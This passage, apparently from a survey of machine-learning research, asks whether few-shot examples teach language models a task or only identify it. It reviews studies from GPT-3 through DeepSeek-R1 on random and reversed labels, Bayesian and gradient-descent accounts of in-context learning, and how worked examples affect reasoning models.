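Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, had more success with question format. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Before training, the 9-billion-weight model GLM4 solved 12.1% of the items in all four forms. After training on all four, it still solved only 19.6%, and training on multiple-choice questions alone brought little improvement. The experiment did not vary separators or spacing, so it is unclear whether the gain would extend to the small formatting changes that Sclar and colleagues studied.

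## Whether examples teach a task or only identify it

Prompt format matters partly because a model has to work out from the prompt what task it faces. It is less clear whether the examples also teach the model how to do the task. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum of possibilities for GPT-3. At one end, the training text already contains examples just like the test items. Further along, the model recognises a known task in a new format, or adapts to one style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill from nothing. They thought that translation had to come from pre-training, and that GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words and use invented ones during the test.

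The case for few-shot testing depends on where a task falls on this spectrum. If the examples only identify the task, they work like an instruction, and the score reflects what the model learned in pre-training. If they teach the task, they are a small training set, and the model can overfit to them.

### GPT-3's own gains

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, on six tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
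|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, but they can't have taught it the answers, because they were about other facts. GPT-3 clearly knew many facts already, since it got 64.3% on TriviaQA with no examples. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the pre-training text, and that GPT-3 adapted to them. On that account, the gain falls between teaching a task and identifying it. The gain on LAMBADA is closer to identification, because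 the examples showed that the answer should be one word. Even using the examples that way took some ability, since the fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%.

The word puzzles are the best candidates for real learning. In one of them, GPT-3 had to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". It rarely succeeded with only an instruction, but with 100 examples it got about two-thirds right. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learned the task during the test, since such puzzles are unlikely to appear in the training text, though they couldn't confirm that.

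A low zero-shot score is weak evidence that the skill was missing, however. GPT-3 also scored low zero-shot on WebQuestions, though it already had much of the knowledge. Perhaps it could also strip out symbols all along and did not follow the instruction. Examples that fully define a task may still not enable a model to do it. GPT-3 got fewer than 1 in 200 reversed words right after a hundred examples, even though the rule is as simple as deleting symbols. It processes text in tokens that average about 0.7 words, so to reverse a word it has to use the spelling inside each token.

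Arithmetic is also hard to classify as a task that examples teach or one they only identify. GPT-3's accuracy on four-digit addition rose from 4.0% with no examples to 14.0% with one and 25.5% with many. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17, so GPT-3 cannot have memorised many answers. But the training text must contain a great deal of addition, so the examples probably prompted the model to use a procedure it had already partly learned.

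Another test gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented verb, "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The meaning was certainly new to the model, but the task of using a word after reading its definition was not. A prompt can therefore supply new information for a familiar task, which a single point on the spectrum does not capture well.

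### The case that examples only identify the task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that few-shot examples mostly serve for "task location", pointing the model to a task it has already learned. They tested this on translation from French to English, because a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach much French. If the examples only locate the task, a better prompt without examples should do as well. Their simplest prompt put "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" where the translation should go. The table gives BLEU scores for a GPT-3 model they believed had 13 billion weights.

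| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the GPT-3 tests, rerun | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

Ten examples added 9.2 points in the original format but only 0.1 in the simple format. The model and the test sentences were the same, so the gain depended on how poor the zero-shot prompt was. A single example lowered the score in the simple format. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that the model treated the example as part of a continuing story and not as a separate case.

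The experiment was small, covering one language pair and two of the smaller GPT-3 models. The researchers' rerun of the original format gave lower scores than OpenAI had published. OpenAI's score with 64 examples was 38.3, higher than any of the researchers' prompts without examples, but they could not reproduce it because of limits on the service. Brown and colleagues had also already placed translation at the recognition end.

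Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They kept the example texts but replaced the correct labels with labels picked at random from the allowed set, so a favorable film review was as likely to be marked negative as positive. A model that learns the task from its examples should do much worse with such a prompt, because the labels no longer depend on the texts.

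The experiments used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each scored by two methods. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the text, and the channel method compares the probabilities of the text given each label. The four smaller models were tested on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt and five random draws of examples. The two largest were tested on six datasets with three draws.

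Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even prompts in which every label was wrong kept 92% to 100% of the gain from examples in three of four cases. The exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, which lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples.

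Min and colleagues then removed other features of the examples to see which ones mattered.

| Feature removed | What they did | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The set of labels | Used random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower with direct scoring, 0 to 2 points lower with channel scoring |
| The kind of text | Replaced the example texts with random sentences from another source | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
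| The format | Gave texts without labels, or labels without texts | Close to having no examples, or worse |

Min et al. (2022) concluded that the examples helped by showing what the texts look like, which answers are allowed, and that an answer follows each text. They wrote that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, their findings suggest that language models do not learn new tasks at test time. The models did learn in a broader sense that includes adapting to the format and the allowed answers.

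The narrower conclusion was stronger than the data supported. When scored directly, several of the models did no better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, and random labels cannot lower the score of a model that is already guessing. The average also hides large differences between datasets. On a set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

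### Testing recognition and learning separately

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two processes names. Task recognition means identifying a known task from the examples and then applying what the model learned in pre-training. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels. If only recognition is at work, the model's answer depends on the example texts and on the labels, but not on which label goes with which text:

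P(y | x, the pairs (x1, y1) to (xK, yK)) = P(y | x, the texts x1 to xK, the labels y1 to yK).

They separated task recognition from task learning by changing the labels on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, a model can only recognize the task. To isolate learning, they removed all wording that hinted at the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that positive reviews might have the label 1 and negative ones 0. They reassigned the labels for every prompt because they had found that some models tend to associate even "0" with negative.

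With random labels, accuracy stayed flat as models grew and as the number of examples rose. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight randomly labelled examples. With arbitrary labels, small models did badly however many examples they had, but large ones improved steadily as the number rose. With 16 examples, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. Min and colleagues' result therefore held mainly for smaller models and short prompts.

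Learning arbitrary labels takes little information, though. Once a model has recognised that the texts are film reviews with opposite opinions, it only has to learn whether 1 means positive or negative, which is one bit. A task with six categories has 720 possible assignments of labels, or about 9.5 bits. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might be connecting the arbitrary labels to concepts from pre-training, which they say could be called an advanced form of recognition.

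Reversed labels are a harder test, because the model has to go against what it learned in pre-training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) used six tasks with two labels each and gave the model 16 examples of each label. They swapped the labels in the examples, so that good reviews, for example, were marked negative and bad ones positive, but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the examples therefore scores well below 50%, while one that ignores them keeps its accuracy.

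When the labels in the examples were reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Because the task had two labels, the other 77.5% of its answers followed the reversed rule. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell no lower than chance. The reversed examples stopped them from using the labels' ordinary meanings but did not get them to use the new ones. Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM also stayed at or above chance, which suggests that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the ordinary meanings of words.

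When the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have no relation to the task, large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. On RTE, an inference task, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the 540-billion-weight model did much better. On easier tasks, such as film reviews, even small models beat guessing. Whether a model can learn from the example pairs therefore depends on both the model and the task.

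Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment and disagreed with its original interpretation. They measured the log-probability of the correct label as well as accuracy, and tried every number of examples that fitted into the prompt. Trying every number required no extra computing, because each label in a long prompt also serves as a test with the examples before it.

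On nine datasets, when a model beat guessing with correct labels, switching to random labels almost always made its predictions worse. For the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 on film reviews, the average log-probability of the right answer was 0.51 higher with correct labels, so the model typically gave the right answer about 1.7 times as much probability. Accuracy often barely changed, which is one reason the earlier study saw so little effect. Kossen and colleagues add that the earlier study used only 16 examples, that only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and that some of its scores may have been close to guessing.

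Another test used a task that no model could have seen before. Two researchers took their private messages to each other and asked Llama-2 which of them had written each one. The model may have known in general how to identify an author, but it couldn't have known how these two people write. Its accuracy rose with the number of examples to well above chance, and larger models did better. This is stronger evidence of learning than the results with arbitrary labels, because the model had to learn the distinction from the examples, not just the labels for it.

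When the labels in the prompt went against a model's preferences from pre-training, its performance levelled off before it fully followed the labels. Extra instructions helped but did not solve the problem. Models also relied more on examples placed closer to the question. Kossen and colleagues conclude that models do learn from labels, but not in the way an ideal learner would.

### The Bayesian account

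A theory from 2021 explains how examples could identify a task without teaching it. In Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, the idea is that each document in the training text has an underlying concept, such as "short biography", which shapes everything in it. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. A few-shot prompt sets off the same inference. In simplified notation, with "task" in place of "concept", the model's prediction is a weighted average over the tasks it knows:

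P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, test item) × P(task | prompt).

More examples shift weight towards the right task. Their prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" illustrates this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model knows two tasks that fit the opening words, giving a person's nationality, with a starting probability of 0.3, and giving their occupation, with 0.7. Suppose also that it gives the correct nationality a probability of 0.8 under the first task and 0.1 under the second.

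Multiplying 0.3 by 0.8 and 0.7 by 0.1 for the first example gives 0.24 and 0.07. The probability of the nationality task is now 0.24 / 0.31, or 0.77. The second example updates this probability in the same way.

| Examples seen | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of answering "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The probability of the right answer more than doubles, although the model has learned nothing about Marie Curie. This probability can never exceed 0.8, because that is how well the model knew the nationalities before the test.

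The same arithmetic explains why wrong labels can work, since the kind of label identifies the task whether or not the label is right. Suppose the prompt swaps the two nationalities, so that Einstein is Indian and Gandhi is German. A wrong nationality is unlikely under either task, but less so under the nationality task, with a probability of perhaps 0.01 against 0.001 under the other. After two such examples, the probability of the nationality task is 0.98, higher than with the correct ones.

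Reversed labels are harder for the theory to explain. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against a task in which "positive" means bad, and assumes that 5% of labels in any task are mistakes. Each reversed example is 19 times as probable under the reversed task as under the usual one (0.95 / 0.05), so five of them are enough to overcome the odds. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-3 32 reversed examples, and it did not switch to the reversed task. By the same arithmetic, its starting odds against that task would have to have been more than 10^40 to one. Either the reversed task was effectively not among those it had learned, or GPT-3 did not weigh the evidence as an ideal Bayesian would.

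Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor eventually picks out the right task, provided that it is among those in the pre-training text. They also had to deal with the fact that prompts are unnatural documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Their theorem requires that each example carry more evidence about the task than the noise that comes from joining unrelated examples together. For every wrong task θ,

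Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim,

where θ* is the right task and the sum runs over the tokens of one example. KL_j measures how strongly the j-th token counts against θ on average, and the two terms on the right are the noise from starting each example afresh and from the separators. Longer examples carry more evidence, so they help even when the extra length is all in the input.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proposes that a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer a concept it learned in pretraining. It tests this with a small artificial dataset in which every document has a hidden concept. After training on the dataset, both Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts. Like GPT-3, the trained networks were sensitive to the order of the examples and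 sometimes did better with none.

Later theories have mostly supported the idea that examples select a task. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that when the pre-training text is a mixture of tasks, a model can efficiently pick up one of them from examples, and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates errors in choosing the task from errors in generalising within it. In its analysis, pre-training data with more rare, extreme cases improve the choice of task, especially when the test data differ from the training data, but hurt generalisation when there is little training data.

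Recognising a task is harder to distinguish from learning one if a model can combine the tasks it knows. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, argue that in-context learning recombines operations found in ordinary language. Tong and Zeng (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, likewise conclude that examples help a model retrieve similar tasks, including simpler ones that it can combine into a harder one. A model that knows 100 operations can form a million chains of three. Picking out one chain takes about 20 bits, and an example with two possible labels supplies at most one bit, so the model would need at least 20 examples. Under the theory, this would still count as identifying a task, even though the model would be doing something it had never done before.

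### Learning inside a frozen network

The other main account is that the network fits a rule to the examples, as a training program would. The clearest evidence comes from small Transformers trained for the purpose. Each training sequence contains pairs of inputs and outputs from a new linear function, such as y = 2x. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the network has to predict outputs for a function that was not in its training data. It can only do this by working out the function from the pairs in its input.

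Such networks can match the accuracy of standard fitting methods. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied them with linear models in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. Wei and colleagues cite this paper as showing that Transformers in simple settings implement methods such as gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks and works by repeatedly adjusting a model's weights a little in the direction that reduces its errors.

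A small calculation shows how a network could do this without changing its weights. Suppose the prompt contains two examples of y = 2x, namely (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the test input is 3. Fitting y = wx by gradient descent from w = 0, with a step size of 0.1, gives after one step

w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1,

so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3. The same number comes from skipping w and adding up the labels, each weighted by 0.1 times the product of its input and the test input:

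(0.1 × 1 × 3) × 2 + (0.1 × 2 × 3) × 4 = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.

A simplified form of attention, without the step that makes the weights sum to one, computes this second sum. It compares the test input with each earlier input and takes a weighted sum of the information stored there. One layer can therefore carry out one training step. A second layer could carry out a second step, which would give w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, closer to the true answer of 6.

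It is uncertain how far this describes real networks. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* uses tests on unfamiliar data to argue that Transformers do not acquire the standard method for fitting lines. A network can match a method's results on the kind of data it trained on without using that method. Language models are even further removed, because nobody trained them on sequences of this sort. However, Wei and colleagues found that sufficiently large language models could sort points described only by lists of numbers into two classes, which is hard to explain as recognising a known task. *Illusion or Algorithm?* concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

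### What "no weight updates" still guarantees

If a frozen network can do the work of training, the absence of weight updates guarantees less than it seems to. In fact, the effect of any prompt on a layer can be rewritten as a change to that layer's weights. Let W be the weights of a layer, a the vector it receives when the prompt contains only the test item, and a′ the vector it receives when the examples are there too. Then

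W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / |a|².

With the examples in the prompt, the layer produces the same output as it would without them if its weights were W + ΔW. This follows from algebra alone and holds for any prompt, including nonsense, so it does not show that the network learns anything. But it does show that examples can have the same effect as a weight update even though the weights stay fixed.

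The remaining guarantees are practical. The examples do not carry over to the next test item, the tester can see all of them, and the context window limits their number. None of this prevents a model from fitting the quirks of the examples it has. Brown and colleagues worried about fine-tuning on large, narrow datasets. If in-context learning works like gradient descent, the size and narrowness of the dataset matter more than the weight updates. Two examples cannot pull a model far from what it learned in pre-training unless each has a big effect, but two thousand might. Test-time training, which temporarily updates the weights using the same examples, would then differ from prompting more in its mechanics than in its risks.

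### Rules that appear only in the prompt

The most direct way to test whether a model can learn from examples is to use a rule it cannot have seen. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) did this with about 1.9 million predictions from each of four models, including GPT-4o. Eight of the nine tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string has an even number of zeros or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. The items used as little ordinary language as possible. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of them, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%.

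The models learned some rules and not others. Averaged over the models, the best prompt reached 94% on finding a fixed pattern in a string, effectively solving the task. It reached 63% on the maze and 61% on judging whether one string is the reverse of another. On the ninth task, which asked for the final balance of a vending machine after a series of operations, it reached only 16%, and more examples hardly helped. The maze and the pattern task need the same kind of simple machine, so the theoretical difficulty of the rules does not explain the 31-point gap between them.

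De Wynter tried up to 100 examples, and average scores were highest with 50 or 100 on seven of the nine tasks. Replacing the task description with random words lowered scores when there were few examples, but with enough examples the scores nearly caught up. The examples could therefore convey the task by themselves. Differences between models also shrank as the number of examples grew. Using only examples with the negative label did not lower GPT-4o's scores on average, unlike with the small models that answered "cat" to everything.

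With two examples and no description, the average score on one maze task was 9%, and with 100 examples it was 77%. Part of this improvement came from learning the answer format. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives about 50%, so a score of 9% must mean that most of the answers were unreadable, which de Wynter counted as wrong. Only the part of the rise above 50% is good evidence of learning the rule.

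Accuracy also fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples, most of all with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but is a weak form of it, because models pick up regularities in the prompt that do not always belong to the task. Brown and colleagues criticised fine-tuning for the same fault, which appeared here with frozen weights and at most 100 examples. Simple methods such as decision trees beat the average prompt on half of the tasks, but they had 2,000 training examples, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the models used theirs. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better.

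The artificial languages that Ghosh and colleagues used also test learning. Prompted models did learn something from the examples, though most learned less than they did from fine-tuning. Translation would test learning too if it used a human language that, unlike French, is missing from the training text.

### What a few-shot gain measures

The gain from examples is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score. If the examples only identify the task, the gain measures how badly the zero-shot prompt specified it. GPT-3's 27-point gain on WebQuestions would then mostly reflect the instruction, and its few-shot score of 41.5% would be the better estimate of what the model knew, because the examples removed some of the confusion about the task. More examples would matter little once the task was clear. Giving a person and a model the same number of examples would not put them in the same position,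 since the model might need examples where the person needs one sentence.

If the examples teach the task, the gain from them measures how quickly the model adapts, which is what the comparison with people is meant to test. The number of examples, K, then matters a lot. A low score may mean that the model needed more examples, and a high score may come from patterns that the examples share with the test set.

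Most gains are a mixture, and a tester can estimate the two parts by adding a run with random labels:

gain = (random labels − zero-shot) + (correct labels − random labels).

Suppose a model scores 40% with no examples, 62% with randomly labelled examples and 65% with correctly labelled ones. About 22 of the 25 points gained come from showing the model the task, and 3 from the labels being correct. Min and colleagues point out that a tester can get the 22 points without labelled data, by attaching random labels to unlabelled texts, so the usual zero-shot score is too low a baseline.

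The split works best for small models. A large model may learn from the random labels too and do worse because of them, which would make the first part too small and the second too large. Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" avoid this, because the model can only score well by using the pairs. They show whether the model can learn from examples, but not how much of its ordinary score comes from doing so. Neither method is easy to apply to translation or other tasks with open-ended answers, because it is hard to write outputs that are wrong for their inputs but otherwise typical of the task.

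## What examples add for instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 straight after pre-training, whereas released models now go through a great deal of further training before they are tested. The few-shot test itself still doesn't update the model's weights, but the further training has already changed them.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how much training a model can receive before a test begins. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, from a base model by reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in fields such as mathematics and programming. A program checked the answers, and training made those that scored above the average for their question more probable. The 10,400 steps made 1.6 passes through the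 data, so the model trained on about 208,000 different questions. By comparison, BERT-Large trained on about 125,000 examples for all of SuperGLUE.

R1 itself went through more stages of training. It was first fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational solutions, then trained with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on reasoning and other data, and trained with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

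### What is left of the 2020 argument

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) argues for few-shot testing over fine-tuning, but DeepSeek-R1 has already been fine-tuned before any test begins. Keeping its weights frozen during the test doesn't remove any shortcuts it learned in earlier training.

DeepSeek's researchers used another model to score replies to open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) shows a run in which that score kept rising while results on Codeforces programming problems fell. The team used these scores as a reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage.

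The reasoning training also made R1 better at mathematics problems it had not seen. R1 scored 78.8% on the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, against 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but no reasoning training. R1's pre-training text ends before that competition, and the mathematics questions in its later training came from competitions before 2023, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain. The olympiad problems are still of a kind familiar from training, so the score is weaker evidence of how well R1 does on other kinds.

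This kind of training also changes what examples can add. A base model needs some sign, such as examples, that it should answer a question and not just continue a document. R1-Zero needed no such sign because it was trained on hundreds of thousands of single questions, each in a template that told it to reason first and then answer. A prompt of solved problems was probably unlike anything in that training.

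### Worked examples against a bare instruction

For mathematics, testers usually give demonstrations that include the reasoning as well as the answer. This method, few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, was introduced in 2022. One widely used example asks how many trees workers planted if a grove had 15 before and 21 after, and its solution explains that 21 − 15 = 6 before giving the answer. Later that year, other researchers found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could bring out similar reasoning without demonstrations, which is called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

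*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether worked examples still add anything, using the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 school word problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion weights), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2, Ministral, and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and mark its final answer with the typesetting code for a box.

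The first finding was that widely used scoring scripts can misread GSM8K answers because they take the last number in the reply. This works when the reply ends with "So the answer is 6", as replies tend to do after demonstrations that end that way. It fails when a model puts its answer in a box and then writes a different number. In one reply, the box held the correct answer, 6, but the script extracted 12.

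This fault lowers zero-shot scores most, because few-shot examples show the model how to end its answer in the format the script expects. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number instead, zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K rose above every few-shot setting. But they corrected only the zero-shot scores, so this comparison shows that the old zero-shot scores were too low and doesn't show that examples are useless.

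In an experiment with the old script, researchers replaced parts of each demonstration with "xxx". Accuracy fell as they masked the question, then the solution as well, and finally the closing phrase too, which brought it back to the uncorrected zero-shot level. The closing phrase still helped when the question and solution were masked, so part of the benefit must have been a readable answer.

The fairer comparison used the corrected script for all settings. Cheng and colleagues tried eight demonstrations chosen in seven ways, including at random, by similarity to the test question and by the complexity of the reasoning. Few-shot accuracy was mostly equal to or below zero-shot accuracy. Where it was higher on GSM8K, the difference was about 0.2 percentage points, or three problems. On MATH, nearly every few-shot setting with the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models did worse than the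 instruction alone.

The weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, did gain significantly from the examples. The scoring was now the same for every setting, so more readable answers cannot explain the gains. Size doesn't explain them either, because Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights did best without examples, while the two older models with 7 billion did better with them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have already trained on so many worked solutions that eight more add nothing new. This fits the pattern, but they did not test it by varying the training.

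### Do strong models ignore the examples?

Cheng and colleagues go further and conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. They replaced half the tokens in the worked solutions with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most settings accuracy barely changed, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, generally led to higher accuracy than the traditional ones, but only occasionally to higher accuracy than zero-shot prompting.

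Their own error counts support a milder conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B scored almost the same on GSM8K with no examples and with eight. It got 91 problems wrong in both settings, 92 wrong only without examples, and 91 wrong only with them. The examples changed the outcome on 183 problems, about 14% of the test, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A model that ignored the examples would not behave like this, so they seem to have led it to different solutions that were no better on average. With that many changes, chance alone would move the gap between the two settings by about 14 problems, or one point, so a lead of 0.2 points is not evidence that either setting is better.

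Despite their names, the corrupted prompts in the paper's printed samples scramble only the solutions and keep each example's question and the full instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the worked reasoning hardly mattered, but not that the demonstrations as a whole hardly mattered. It also covers only mathematics, where a short instruction specifies nearly all of the task.

### Reasoning models

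Few-shot examples can lower the performance of models trained to reason at length. Guo and colleagues write that few-shot prompting of R1 "consistently degrades its performance", but they give no figures for the drop. They recommend describing the problem directly and stating the output format. In the *Nature* supplement, the claim is only that worked examples "may hurt".

*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm that examples can do to reasoning models. One possible reason for the harm was that the standard examples date from weaker models and are poorer than what a reasoning model writes unaided, so the study used long solutions written by R1. For each test question, software searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put them in the prompt. The questions came from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a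 set of very hard science questions. The study tested three small Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Adding examples lowered every model's accuracy on both tests, and adding more lowered it further. On AIME, accuracy fell by 6% to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA, it fell by 1% to 5% with one example and by 4% to 8% with three. The two models trained on R1's output had already learned from solutions in the same style as the examples, so unfamiliar style is unlikely to be the cause.

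Wang and colleagues read the outputs and found two kinds of failure. Sometimes the model treated the test question as if it were the example. In one case both used the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused the example's trick for splitting the digits into two groups, although the test question was about divisibility by 22. Other times the model missed a method in the example that would have helped. One example listed every pair of neighbours to rule some out, and the test question needed the same listing for three chairs in a row. The model instead forbade any two neighbours.

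A model that copies a step from an example because the two problems look alike is overfitting to the examples. Choosing examples for their similarity to the test problem may have made this more likely, and randomly chosen examples might do less harm.

Reasoning models can still benefit from examples if the procedure prevents copying. Wang and colleagues had the model compare a worked example with the new problem, write down which techniques carried over, and then solve the new problem from those notes without seeing the worked solution. A version that also let the model revise its reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's AIME score by 12.0 points over answering directly. OpenAI's o1-mini gained 2.7 points. But the method runs the model several times per question to get better answers, so it is no longer a plain few-shot test.

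### A result in the other direction

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave six mathematics tests to five models trained on R1's output and two similar models from other developers. In 72% of cases, prompts with five worked examples or with the "step by step" sentence beat the question alone. These are some of the R1-trained models' accuracy figures, in per cent.

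| Model size (weights) | Test | Bare question | "Think step by step" | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 5.7 | 32.8 | 31.3 |
| 8 billion | GSM8K | 78.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| 8 billion | AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| 32 billion | GSM8K | 82.7 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| 32 billion | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

The largest model's impressive-looking gain on AIME starts from a strangely low baseline. Given only the question, the 32-billion-weight model solved three of the 30 problems, while the 8-billion-weight model solved eleven. A reasoning model that gets 5.7% on school word problems is probably not being tested properly either.

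Ge and colleagues report a likely cause. They counted phrases such as "Wait", which signal that the model is rechecking its work. On AIME, the largest model produced an average of 414 per problem when given only the question and fewer than three when also given worked examples. Hundreds of such phrases suggest that the model was stuck in a loop. The *Nature* supplement reports that long reasoning also repeated itself more often when DeepSeek's researchers always took the most probable next token. They therefore sampled tokens with some randomness and averaged over as many as 64 answers per question.

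On this reading, the examples made up for a faulty set-up. That would also explain why Wang and colleagues saw losses on two of the same models, although their examples were much longer and the AIME problems came from a different year. Both studies found that more examples are not better, and Ge and colleagues got their best results with just one. A tester who sees a reasoning model improve with examples should check the zero-shot outputs before drawing a conclusion about the model.

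### What R1 does with wrong labels

Strong models do follow examples when the prompt contains no other guidance. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) repeated the reversed-label test that earlier researchers had run on GPT-3 and PaLM. Each prompt contained 32 film-review sentences, 16 of each label, with some of the labels reversed and no instruction. The researchers scored R1's answers on 100 new sentences against the true labels.

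| Labels reversed | Accuracy against the true labels | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

When all the labels were reversed, R1 gave the reversed answer 94% of the time, compared with 77.5% for text-davinci-002 in the earlier study. The examples consistently defined a new rule, and R1 applied it. This result also limits what Cheng's experiments can show about strong models in general, because the instruction in those prompts already specified the task.

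The middle rows are less reassuring. With half of the labels reversed, the labels carry no information, yet R1 still went against the true label a quarter of the time. With three quarters reversed, it wrote the most and sometimes looked for elaborate rules. In one case it decided that a sentence was positive if it contained an even number of "e"s, and it used this rule despite having noticed that it did not fit all the examples.

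R1 had overfitted to a single prompt, and the steps that led to this were readable. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to find the right rule, but also to find a wrong one that roughly fits.

### How laboratories and researchers test now

According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek switched to zero-shot prompts for R1 on three benchmarks that normally use few-shot prompts: MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and the Chinese tests C-Eval and CLUEWSC. It kept three demonstrations for DROP, a reading and arithmetic test, where R1 scored 92.2 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.6. Without a zero-shot run on DROP, it is unclear whether the demonstrations lowered R1's score.

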